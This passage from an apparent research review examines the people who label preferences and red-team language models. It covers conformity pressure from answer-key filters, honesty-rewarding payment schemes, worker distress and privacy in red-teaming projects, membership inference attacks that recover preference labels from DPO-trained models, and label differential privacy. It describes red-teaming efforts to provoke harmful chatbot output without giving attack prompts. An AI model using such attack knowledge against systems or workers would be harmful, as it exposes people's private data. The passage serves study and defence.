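The filter distorts the data even if nobody lies. Suppose 60% of workers share the platform's taste and match the answer key 90% of the time, while the other 40% match it 70% of the time. After one ten-question test, these dissenters make up about 22% of the remaining workers. On a pair that the two groups judge differently, the remaining workers' honest labels split 78/22, almost the same as if everyone had stayed and half the dissenters had lied.

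Filters that don't use an answer key can change results too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed workers whose answers were highly inconsistent, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This may well have improved the labels, but the size of the change shows how much a developer can influence the results by choosing whose labels count.

### Do workers guess what the client wants?

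*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on 24 interviews and on observation at an image-labelling company in Buenos Aires and a company in Sofia. One team in Buenos Aires had to invent its own categories for vehicles filmed at a petrol station, in the hope of winning a new client. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, a quality analyst. Her job was to check labels, and the team was counting cars and trucks, so her remark is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

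Much of what Miceli and colleagues found looks more like deference than dishonesty. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, had been sure of her interpretation on an earlier project, but when the client rejected the work, she concluded that she had been wrong all along rather than that she and the client disagreed. Most workers found the clients' categories self-evident, even when they had to assign strangers in photographs to ethnic groups. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) similarly found that full-time labelling staff rarely questioned how managers and clients influenced their understanding of the data. If workers sincerely adopt the client's view, their labels are honest, and c is zero because there is nothing to misreport.

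The conflict is sharper in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), for which Miceli and Posada interviewed 55 people between 2019 and 2021, including 43 workers in Venezuela and Argentina. Gonzalo, a Venezuelan worker who labelled hateful posts on social media, knew that his client disagreed with him about what was hateful. He said that the client would not count a sentence about kicking Latinos out as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. "If they don't consider something hateful, they will mark your work as wrong," he said.

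Miceli and Posada also collected 210 instruction documents. One told workers that the client valued their "individual opinion" but also warned that people who gave low-quality responses would be "banned and not paid". A ban could do serious harm. Olivia, a worker with diabetes, paid for her insulin from her platform earnings and had no other income. Platforms also withheld pay until a worker had earned a minimum of between $5 and $12, and anyone banned before reaching it lost the money.

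These workers mostly labelled images and posts, but some tasks came close to preference labelling, such as choosing the better of two lists of search suggestions. The researchers found many interviewees through online groups where workers help one another, so the sample may over-represent people who discuss how to avoid bans.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "performative alignment" for workers suppressing their own view and guessing at the client's. The review covers 346 papers and includes no interviews of its own. It cites three works for the claim about guessing, one of which is Miceli and Posada's, so the review should not count as separate confirmation.

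Evidence from people who train language models shows the penalties more directly, but not the guessing. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews, nearly all with such workers. One worker in India compared pairs of chatbot answers for Outlier for about three days and earned $20 to $30. The company then suspended the worker's account for an unspecified breach of policy and paid nothing. This shows that L can be large in preference labelling. Workers who don't know which rule they broke have reason to be cautious in everything, including their choices between answers. But nobody in the article describes choosing an answer to please a reviewer, so the guessing remains an inference from other kinds of labelling.

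### When matching the standard is the job

Many clients would say there is nothing wrong with a worker giving the expected answer, because that is what they are paying for. If a policy bars a chatbot from recommending particular shares, a worker who likes such a recommendation should still mark it down. Clients also don't want a worker's independent opinion on what a police car is. Cecilia, a Venezuelan worker who labelled street scenes for self-driving cars, learned in training that mislabelling a police car as an ordinary car could cause a terrible accident.

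This reply is right for only some tasks. To tell which, Coyne asks why a developer should take a worker's judgment into account, and gives three possible answers.

In the extension model, workers apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. In the evidence model, they provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public and the developer has agreed to let them. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

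| Purpose of the label | Should the worker predict the developer's answer? | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Yes | The developer's gold questions; agreement between workers |
| Evidence about a fact | No | Agreement between workers |
| Evidence about a community's views | No | Neither |
| Authority | No | Neither |

Conformity is a fault in every row of the table except the top one. If a developer wants to know what a community finds offensive but removes workers who disagree with its own staff, it discards the information it is paying for. Coyne calls this self-defeat. A developer may also tell the public that a broad group of people shaped its model when it kept only those who agreed with it. It would then appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control.

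Even in extension work, predicting what the reviewer will accept isn't always the same as applying the standard. A policy might require a chatbot to point out when a plan is unaffordable, while a particular reviewer keeps rejecting blunt answers. A worker who follows the reviewer against the policy gives a conforming label, which reflects the reviewer's taste instead of the developer's policy.

The standard can also change. OpenAI told workers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when it was collecting training data for InstructGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A worker who followed the earlier instructions perfectly would have failed some questions if marked by the later ones.

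If workers disagree because the standard is vague, a developer can improve the standard instead of penalising the workers. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a dataset of safety judgments by 70 full-time workers who at first often disagreed with the researchers, for instance over how a chatbot should discuss gun control or the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers decided their criteria for a harmful answer were too simple, and agreement rose by about 15% after they revised them. A clearer rule can raise agreement without changing anyone's opinion of gun control. However, the agreement rate does not measure how many workers understood the rule better and how many gave in.

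Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and choosing the right model for each. For the restaurant answers, a platform could ask the worker whether each answer gets the figures right, whether it follows the company's policy on financial advice, and which one she would rather receive. It could then score her response on policy against a key without pressuring her about which answer she prefers.

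### Can a platform pay for honesty without an answer key?

Economists and psychologists have designed payment rules that reward honest opinions when nobody knows the right answer. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, asks each worker for two things: her own choice, and her estimate of how many others will make each choice. It then rewards choices that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The main part of the score is

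score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's estimates. A smaller part rewards accurate estimates.

Suppose 40% of workers choose the blunt answer, but the group predicted that only 30% would. Those workers each score ln(0.40/0.30) ≈ 0.29. The other 60% choose the encouraging answer, but the group predicted 70%, so they each score ln(0.60/0.70) ≈ −0.15. This rule gives the minority the higher score, whereas an agreement filter would have penalised them.

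The method works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to other people's. Someone who prefers the blunt answer usually expects it to be more popular than others think, so she expects to do best by choosing honestly. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no worker gains by lying if the rest are honest. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same general beliefs and differ only because their own opinions give them different clues.

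Experienced workers may not fit that assumption. If everyone has learned that 40% of people like blunt answers, the actual and predicted shares are equal and both choices score zero. Workers then have no reason to lie, but they also earn nothing for reading carefully. A worker might also notice that blunt answers are repeatedly more popular than predicted and choose them for the money.

Peer prediction compares workers' answers instead of asking for estimates. The original version, by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser (2005), pays a worker according to how well her report predicts another worker's. In a simpler version by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013), two workers gain a point if their labels match on the same task and lose one if one worker's label on one task matches the other's on an unrelated task. The deduction removes the reward for always giving the same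 answer.

If 80% of workers prefer the blunt answer on half of all pairs, and 80% prefer the encouraging one on the other half, two honest workers match on the same pair 68% of the time and on unrelated pairs 50% of the time. Each earns the difference, which averages 0.18 points. A worker who always picks the encouraging answer matches an honest worker half the time in both cases, and so earns nothing on average.

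But a worker who knows her taste is unusual still has a reason to hide it. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other worker shares her view, she does better by giving the answer she expects the other worker to give. The same honesty condition applies here, with the other worker in place of the reviewer and the lost reward in place of the penalty.

Workers can also agree on something other than their honest opinions. If they could all tell which answer the client seemed to want and chose it, they would match on every shared pair and earn 0.50 points each instead of 0.18. They would not need to conspire, because a clear style guide or a few rejected tasks could give them all the same idea. Miceli and Posada found that some workers already write guides for one another on how to keep their accuracy scores high and avoid bans.

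Both methods need several labels for each pair, but many developers buy only one. Workers must also believe that honest answers are rewarded under a rule most of them would find hard to understand. A simpler option is to score workers only on the facts, such as whether the projected income covers the rent, and not on their final choice between the answers.

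## What changes when the job is to attack a model?

Workers who compare two answers judge text that a model wrote, but a worker who attacks a model writes much of the text herself, and some of it may be hateful, sexual or criminal. The platform can store her text under an account tied to her legal name, and anyone who read it out of context might take it for her own opinion.

Records of her preparation could look just as bad. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that a worker may have to research hateful groups before she can imitate them. One worker who spoke to Zhang, Amores and colleagues for *AURA* (2024) read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. A tool that takes a screenshot every minute, like the one used on some Outlier projects, could capture such reading, and session replay could preserve attacks she typed and then deleted. After the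 security failures at Scale AI and Mercor, workers have reason to wonder who else might see these records.

A record of the assignment can also protect her. If the text surfaces, the record is her best evidence that she wrote it for work. The platform also needs to tell a paid tester from someone planning a crime. These are good reasons to keep the record, but they don't justify showing her name to everyone who reads the attack.

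Workers who attack a model may reveal more about themselves than other workers do. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant at a 2023 red-teaming event who got more interesting results by using "your own experience to attack the system". A gay worker may write a more realistic attack if he uses insults that people have aimed at him, but the text could then reveal his sexuality.

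### Anthropic's attackers in 2021 and 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project in which Anthropic recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 through MTurk and 17 through Upwork, to try to get a chatbot to say something harmful. They made 38,961 attempts between November 2021 and June 2022. After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. These choices were preference labels, and Anthropic used some of them to train a reward model.

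The researchers asked about gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability, and 115 workers answered. Nobody chose "prefer not to say" for sexual orientation, though people who disliked such questions may have skipped the survey. The researchers kept the survey anonymous to protect the workers' privacy, and so gave up studying whether different groups attacked the models differently.

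Anthropic then published the attacks. Each came with the worker's description of what she was trying to do, the type of platform she came from, and an arbitrary number that linked it to her other attacks. The instructions had told workers that the company might publish unattributed transcripts and had warned them to leave out personal details. The researchers also used a program to find and remove details such as addresses and phone numbers, but acknowledged that it might have missed some.

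They nevertheless stated that nobody could identify an individual from the dataset, which seems too confident. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, and that much writing by one person could reveal a lot about them even without a name.

Workers could choose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to stay within their personal tolerance and take breaks. A smaller group from Upwork reviewed 1,000 of the attacks and had more protection. They could preview a conversation and skip it, and they could talk to one another and the researchers in a shared chat channel. They also earned at least $20 an hour. Professionals the researchers consulted had recommended paying for time instead of quotas, but the MTurk attackers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Some of them wrote repetitive attacks, which took less time.

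The published well-being figures come only from the reviewers. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 survey responses, which averaged 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed on a scale from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues report that the attackers enjoyed their work too, based on surveys and informal feedback, but give no comparable scores for them. The reviewers' low scores are weak evidence about people who wrote hundreds of attacks with less support.

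### Matching workers to the group under attack

Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) made much more use of personal details. It recruited 313 people in the United States, of whom 225 attacked a chatbot and 286 rated conversations, with many doing both. A program assigned each attacker a rule that they had to get the chatbot to break. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also assigned a target group, defined by race, gender or both.

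Members of the target group carried out half of these attacks, and other workers did the rest. Raters normally belonged to the target group, but the researchers collected some ratings from outsiders for comparison.

| Outcome | Members of the target group | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judged that the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Raters judged that the chatbot broke the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% |
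| Attackers got the chatbot to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attackers got the chatbot to break any rule | 41% | 35% |

Only the difference in hate speech ratings is statistically significant. Members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, which outsiders can easily overlook, though a higher rate of objections does not prove that members judged more accurately.

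The results give developers a better reason to ask raters for their race and gender than to ask attackers for theirs. Writing abuse about their own group is very distressing for attackers, and in the study their attacks did not clearly succeed more often. These attacks may still be more realistic, as Weidinger and colleagues expected, but a success rate does not measure realism.

Matching works only if the researchers can connect a worker's demographic answers to her account, which Anthropic's anonymous survey made impossible. STAR used only race and gender for matching, but its voluntary questionnaire also covered religion and health, and about a third of the workers reported anxiety. About four of the 313 workers were Muslim and about six were non-binary, so a record that combined two or three such details could identify one person.

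Members of a small group also have to rate all the abuse aimed at that group. One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted diverse teams but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect.

The instructions assured attackers that "nothing you say will ever be attributed back to you". The promise was about how the researchers would use the data, because they still had to know which account made each attack to compare members with outsiders. Like other privacy protections, the promise can make workers more candid only if they believe it. When two raters disagreed strongly, a third read their reasons and gave another rating. The researchers asked the third rater for an honest opinion and promised not to tell the first two, which removed one reason to be tactful.

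### Why workers do not always get a warning

*Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 people who design tasks for online workers, 16 in industry and seven at universities. Nine had run tasks in which workers tried to provoke harmful output. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, each designer talked through a real task with sensitive content and explained what they had told workers. This gives only the designers' side, and Qian and colleagues note that the interviews may not represent large commercial labelling operations.

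Some designers feared that a warning would influence workers' answers. Others worried that it would discourage people and slow the project. One assumed that most online workers had already seen the worst of the internet. Another said their company had guidelines on informing workers but no penalty for ignoring them.

Designers who gave warnings often cited their personal ethics. Some also wanted to avoid complaints, satisfy academic reviewers, or build a good reputation among workers. Several thought prepared workers gave better answers, and one had noticed more short, vague answers after an inadequate warning.

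The worry that a warning about the topic will influence answers matters less in red teaming than in an opinion survey. A worker whose job is to provoke harmful output already knows roughly what to expect, so a warning that the topic is child abuse would hardly affect the result.

Even a clear warning helps little if a worker cannot afford to act on it. One designer told workers that leaving partway through would not count against them, but that they would lose their pay for the task. A worker who becomes distressed near the end then has to finish or go unpaid for the work she has already done.

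Designers can also fail to hear about the harm. One platform offered its feedback form only at the end of a task, so workers who left early never saw it. One designer, aware of this, made a form appear when somebody tried to leave. Another stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints. A third was surprised when a worker reported that a task had given him post-traumatic stress disorder.

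### What the work does to people

In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or attacked models, and interviewed 22. Some described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. People who were better at red teaming could feel worse about themselves because of what they had made the model produce.

The averages were less alarming. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, and respondents on average rated their sleep quality between fair and good. But only nine respondents did any red teaming, and more than three quarters of the whole sample were full-time employees. The study shows that red teaming can distress people, but not how often it distresses contractors on labelling platforms.

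Abusing a machine can upset people. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman. They showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she was not real. Those who communicated with her only by text reacted too, but less strongly. Pendse and colleagues did not measure distress among attackers themselves, and draw mainly on research into actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators.

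Distress can also affect labels. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees warned that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgment. A worker who has read a thousand violent answers may honestly rate the next one as mild, even though it would horrify someone new to such content. If many workers harden in the same way, a reward model trained on their labels will penalize harmful answers too little.

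### Harm left unreported

Workers who depend on a platform for income may not want to tell it that they are struggling. *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a report by the labour rights organisation Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 content moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. It describes workers silenced by non-disclosure agreements and punished by companies for speaking out. According to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, Equidem also surveyed 76 workers, who reported 60 incidents of psychological harm. Some workers may have reported more than one incident, so these figures do not show what share of workers were harmed.

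*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a report by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, summarises the companies' replies. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Meta said it requires its contractors to provide trained support on site around the clock, and Remotasks pointed to an anonymous hotline. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not respond. A hotline gives workers somewhere to report harm, but they may not trust it.

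Other workers are also afraid to speak openly. In an article republished in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025), someone who rated Google's AI asked for anonymity for fear of professional reprisal, though the complaint was about pay and the value of the work. A platform can also end a contractor's income without formally dismissing her. In *New Report by AFP* (Casilli, 2025), Kenyan workers say that Remotasks suddenly cut off their access in March 2024 and did not pay what it owed them. The company replied that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Whichever account is right, workers who hear of such cases have a reason not to seem troublesome.

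Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, such as therapy, but only five of the nine who did red teaming used it. One possible reason is fear of losing work. Zhang and colleagues think it is partly because the role is new. An occasional red teamer was content to take a walk or play Tetris instead.

These studies found distress and fear of speaking out. None of them compared what the same people told their platform and an independent researcher, so it is an inference that workers hide distress specifically from the platform that scores them. The inference is plausible enough that a developer should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that nobody has been harmed.

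Anthropic told AFP that it requires subcontractors to follow rules on the well-being of workers who handle sensitive content. Pendse and colleagues propose going further by creating places outside the company where attackers from different firms could talk about their experiences. Non-disclosure agreements usually cover the flaws that attackers find, but may not cover how the work made them feel. Workers could trust counselling more easily if the counsellor reported nothing to the platform and had no influence over who got the next project.

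### Attacks left untried

A worker might also think of an attack and decide not to type it, because she does not want it stored under her name. None of these studies documents such a case. The risk is an inference from research in which people disclosed more in private, and from online workers' worries about being identified.

If it does happen, it does a different kind of damage from a dishonest preference label. A reward model learns from the overall pattern of many labels, but a developer may need only one worker to discover a flaw. Suppose 100 workers each have a 2% chance of trying a particular attack. The chance that at least one of them tries it is

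1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If half of the workers who would have tried the attack hold back, the chance of finding the flaw falls to 63%. If nine in ten hold back, it falls to 18%. Hiring more workers helps as long as a few are still willing to try, but not if everybody avoids the same subject.

In Anthropic's dataset, attacks involving child abuse, self-harm or terrorism were less common than those involving discrimination or hate speech, and Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to make the models write harmful computer code. Workers may have avoided some of the rarer subjects because they feared having their attempts recorded, but they may also have been following the advice to stay within their personal tolerance. The lack of attempts to get harmful code probably has a simpler explanation, since the instructions did not mention code and few of the workers may have been programmers.

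Assigning topics, as STAR did, can fill some of these gaps. It also gives the worker an explanation for what she wrote, although she may need a way to refuse a topic without losing pay. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees preferred running attacks from a prepared list because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". But a prepared list contains only attacks someone else has already thought of.

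Pendse and colleagues also suggest that attackers use a separate username or alias. They intend it to help people leave the role behind after work, but it could also make workers bolder by hiding their names from reviewers and colleagues. It would help less for a worker who mainly fears the platform, which would still know who was using the alias.

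## Can labels be separated from the person who gave them?

An alias stops protecting a worker once somebody can match it to her name. The same is true of a worker ID.

### How a code can lead to a name

Amazon's MTurk gives every worker a 14-character ID. The people who post tasks do not normally see workers' names, so many researchers assumed the ID was anonymous. In March 2013, Matt Lease of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues at five other universities announced that it was not. According to UT Austin News' *Amazon’s Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013), Amazon used the same ID for everything else a person did on its site. Typing an ID into a search engine often turned up the worker's product reviews and wish lists, and sometimes a name and a photograph. In his announcement to fellow researchers, *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* (2013), Lease wrote that this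 exposed private information about some workers.

If a researcher published a spreadsheet of labels with the original IDs, anyone could use those IDs to search for the workers' Amazon customer profiles, without hacking. The IDs end up in such spreadsheets because MTurk attaches them to survey answers so that requesters can review the work and pay for it, according to guidance from Iowa State University. Amazon told Lease that it was unlikely to separate the IDs from its customer profiles and would probably try to educate workers about the link instead.

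Replacing each ID with a random number, as Anthropic did when it published its red-teaming data, prevents this kind of search. But the number still groups everything one person wrote or chose. Suppose a dataset contains 400 medical comparisons by one worker, who explains her choices in Portuguese and mentions her cardiology patients. A colleague who knows she trains chatbots might recognise her, and would then know her views on abortion and assisted dying.

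### Why researchers publish labels worker by worker

Developers could avoid much of this risk by publishing only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. But Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz found in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) that combined labels represented some workers and social groups less well than others, and they recommended releasing each worker's labels separately.

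The PRISM dataset (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) links ratings from 8,011 conversations with 21 language models to survey answers from the 1,500 participants, who came from 75 countries. Researchers can use these links to study whether people of different ages or religions want different things from a chatbot, which they couldn't learn from a list of majority choices. However, the dataset averages only 20 participants per country. In a country with few participants, an age group and a religion may be enough to single out one person.

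### What a trained model reveals

Labels can also leak through a model trained on them. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to work out whether a particular example was in its training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) designed such an attack for preference data in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*. It compares the trained model with a reference model. If training has raised the probability of the preferred answer much more than that of the rejected one, the pair was probably in the training data.

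Feng and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaks more than the traditional method, which uses a reward model and never trains the language model directly on workers' choices. They also argue mathematically, using several simplifications, that DPO fits its training pairs more closely.

Two later studies measured the leak. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well an attacker could guess which of two answers a worker had preferred. Ordinary DPO raised the attacker's success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points more on training pairs than on pairs the model had not seen. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) ran Feng and colleagues' attack on three models trained with DPO. Given one example from the training data and one from outside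 it, the attack would rank the training example higher 65% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These attacks recover a label but no name. To learn anything about a particular worker, the attacker must also know that she judged that pair. A platform's staff or anyone with leaked task records could know this.

A model can also reveal what a group believes. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) trained a language model on average answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, politics and social norms. An attacker who had the model's parameters could often tell which region a set of answers came from. The attack identified only regions, and removing respondents' names would not have stopped it.

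### Flipping some labels at random

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions, protects people by making each recorded answer unreliable. Suppose the worker who compares the two answers about the restaurant picks the blunt one. Software keeps her choice with probability

k = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and otherwise records the encouraging answer. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more flipping. At ε = 1 the software keeps 73% of labels and flips 27%. Someone who had no idea which answer she preferred could then become at most 73% sure after seeing the record, and she could always blame the software for an unpopular choice.

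This is the simplest way to achieve label differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single label from what a company releases or trains. Changing one label can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, or about 2.7 times at ε = 1.

If a share p of workers prefers answer A, the share of recorded labels for A is

observed share = kp + (1 − k)(1 − p)

At ε = 1, a true 60% appears as 54.6%. This is the same distortion as if workers tossed a coin for 54% of their labels, but the developer knows exactly how much flipping took place and can reverse it:

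p = (observed share − (1 − k)) / (2k − 1) = (0.546 − 0.269) / 0.462 ≈ 0.60

The correction also magnifies chance errors, so the developer needs more labels. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), Wu, Thareja and colleagues show that n flipped labels are about as informative as ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² × n ordinary ones. At ε = 1, the developer needs about 4.7 times as many labels. For a pair that splits workers 60/40, the exact figure is 4.8, because flipping moves the split closer to 50/50, where chance variation is slightly larger.

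| ε | Labels kept | A true 60% appears as | Labels needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 52.4% | 17.3 times as many |
| 1 | 73% | 54.6% | 4.8 times as many |
| 2 | 88% | 57.6% | 1.8 times as many |
| 3 | 95% | 59.1% | 1.2 times as many |

A company can claim differential privacy while protecting almost nothing, because the claim is true for any ε. Qi and colleagues calculate that at ε = 9, with 1,500 training labels and four possible answers to each question, randomised response would change less than one label on average.

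Workers' protection also depends on who flips the labels. In the version that Wu and colleagues study, software randomises each label before the developer receives it, so the developer never has the true one. In the other common version, the developer collects true labels and adds randomness during training, which protects workers from outsiders who examine the finished model, but not from the developer or the platform.

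### What does the guarantee cover?

Label differential privacy treats the prompt and the two answers as public and protects only the choice between them. This suits a worker who chooses between two model-written texts, but it doesn't protect one whose own words are in the data, such as a red teamer who drew on insults that people have aimed at him.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, instead protect the whole record (the prompt, both answers and the choice). They were thinking of chatbot users rather than workers. Their example is a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Those details might identify the engineer even without a name. Whole-record privacy would also suit attack prompts and ideal answers, but it needs more noise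 because there is more to hide.

Most workers supply many labels, and protecting each one separately does not hide an opinion that shows up across all of them. Suppose a worker compares 100 pairs of answers about immigration and always prefers the more restrictive one. At ε = 1, about 73 of her 100 recorded labels will still favour restriction. If she had no leaning, the number would rarely exceed 60. Someone who sees all 100 labels can therefore tell which way she leans on immigration, even though they can't be sure which answer she chose in any one pair.

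The ε values of one worker's labels add up. Fifty labels with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 50, which is no protection in practice. To protect all 50 together at ε = 3, randomised response has to give each label an ε of 0.06. It then keeps a label 51.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and the developer needs more than 1,100 times as many labels.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, looked for a way to protect everything one person contributed while adding less noise. Their method averages the effects each worker's labels would have on the reward model, so each worker counts once however many labels she gave. It checks that most workers' averages are close together, drops those far from the rest, and adds noise to the combined result. Because the remaining averages are similar, a fairly small amount of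 noise can hide any one of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this protection on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 contributors and 50 labels from each. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those the same model wrote before preference training. At ε = 3, the trained model's summaries won less than half the time with every private method they tried, so training on the protected labels made the summaries worse. At ε = 8, the summaries produced with their own method won 63% of the time for one model, but e⁸ is almost 3,000, so the formal guarantee at that level is weak.

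Dropping outlying workers could also remove honest workers with minority tastes, much as an agreement filter does. A worker whose taste consistently differs from everyone else's has an unusual average, which the method is designed to discard. She would lose no pay and so have no reason to misreport, but the reward model would learn less from her.

### Training on private preferences

Three methods from 2026 protect one label or one record at a time, and they give up much less quality.

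Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, adapts DPO. In each training step, DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it makes a larger correction when the model currently leans towards the wrong answer. Reversing a label changes this correction along a single line, which depends only on the texts. PrivDPO therefore randomises the size and direction of the correction along that line and leaves everything else alone. If ordinary DPO would make a correction of size ψ, PrivDPO uses

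- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1) otherwise.

Suppose ψ is 0.5 and ε is 1. The correction is then about +1.08 in 73% of cases and −1.08 in the other 27%. The model often moves the wrong way, but the average correction is still 0.5. Flipping labels and training on them as usual would make the average too small.

The table shows how often each trained model favoured the answer people had preferred, on test pairs from Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data.

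| Training method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, no privacy | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 58.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Randomised response, ε = 0.5 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO loses between one and three percentage points. At ε = 0.5, the attacker's extra success on training pairs falls from 7–10 points to less than one. PrivDPO's advantage over randomised response was much larger in a model with 32 billion parameters (65.2% against 55.5%). Most of the results come from a single training run, so differences of a point or so may not mean much. The dataset has 161,000 pairs, and a specialist project with only a few thousand labels could lose more.

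Cho and Sun add noise only while training the reward model and leave the language model unchanged. For each question, the language model writes several answers and the private reward model picks the best. This step needs no more noise because it doesn't use the workers' data. With ε between 0.5 and 2, their reward model agreed with people's preferences on 58.9% to 59.7% of test pairs, compared with 52% to 53% for two methods that add noise to the language model's own training.

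The comparison is imperfect because Cho and Sun scored their reward model directly but judged the other methods by the probability the language model assigned to each answer. Their reward model's accuracy also barely improved as they reduced the noise. They attribute this to the model's simplicity, since they trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model.

Gao and Yang's method replaces the real preferences with artificial ones:

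1. It represents each real comparison as a list of numbers describing how the preferred answer differs from the rejected one, and sorts the comparisons into groups with similar tastes.
2. It trains a small private reward model for each group.
3. A language model writes five answers to each of many public prompts. One of the group reward models, chosen at random in proportion to the size of its group, picks the best and the worst.

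The developer can then train any model on these artificial pairs without further loss of privacy. At ε = 2, GPT-4o judged the resulting model's answers better than the preferred answers in Anthropic's dataset 56.5% of the time. Models trained on the real data scored 37.0% with privacy protection and 38.7% without it. The success of membership inference attacks also fell almost to the level of guessing.

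The artificial answers came from a newer language model, and the result depends heavily on which one, so it does not show that privacy improves models. When Gao and Yang trained Llama-3-8B on another dataset at ε = 4, it scored 60.3% with artificial pairs from one generator and 42.3% with pairs from another, compared with 45.8% for private training on the real data. They report that the method still has an advantage when every method uses the same prompts or the same generator.

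PrivDPO and the methods from Cho and Sun and from Gao and Yang all need the workers' true preferences before they can add noise. They protect workers from people who obtain the trained model or the artificial data, but they don't help a worker who fears her reviewer or her platform.

### Would workers be more honest?

The best evidence comes from surveys, where randomised response was meant to encourage honesty. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2005) combined decades of experiments. In six studies that could check individual answers, an average of 38% of answers were wrong under randomised response, compared with 49% under other methods. The advantage was greater for more sensitive topics. This supports the idea that protection makes people more candid, although it does not eliminate false answers.

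Most studies of this kind cannot check individual answers, so they treat more admissions as more honesty. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) tested that assumption in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*. They used the crosswise model, in which people consider a sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January, and report only whether the two answers are the same. They included questions to which almost everybody's true answer was no, such as whether the person had ever had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The method still produced a noticeable number of apparent cases. Some participants had probably misunderstood the instructions or answered carelessly, so part of the rise in admissions in earlier studies may also have come from such mistakes.

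On a labelling platform, software could do the randomising, which would spare workers the confusing instructions. But workers would then have to trust the software, whereas a survey participant who tosses her own coin can see that it protects her. Workers would have good reason to doubt the software if the platform also used session replay, which can record their real clicks before the software flips the labels.

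Randomised response would also weaken the pressure from a reviewer who scores the recorded labels. If the software may flip a worker's label, choosing the expected answer does less to prevent a mismatch. In the earlier notation (q is the chance that the reviewer shares her view, L the cost of a mismatch and c her discomfort at misreporting), honesty now pays if

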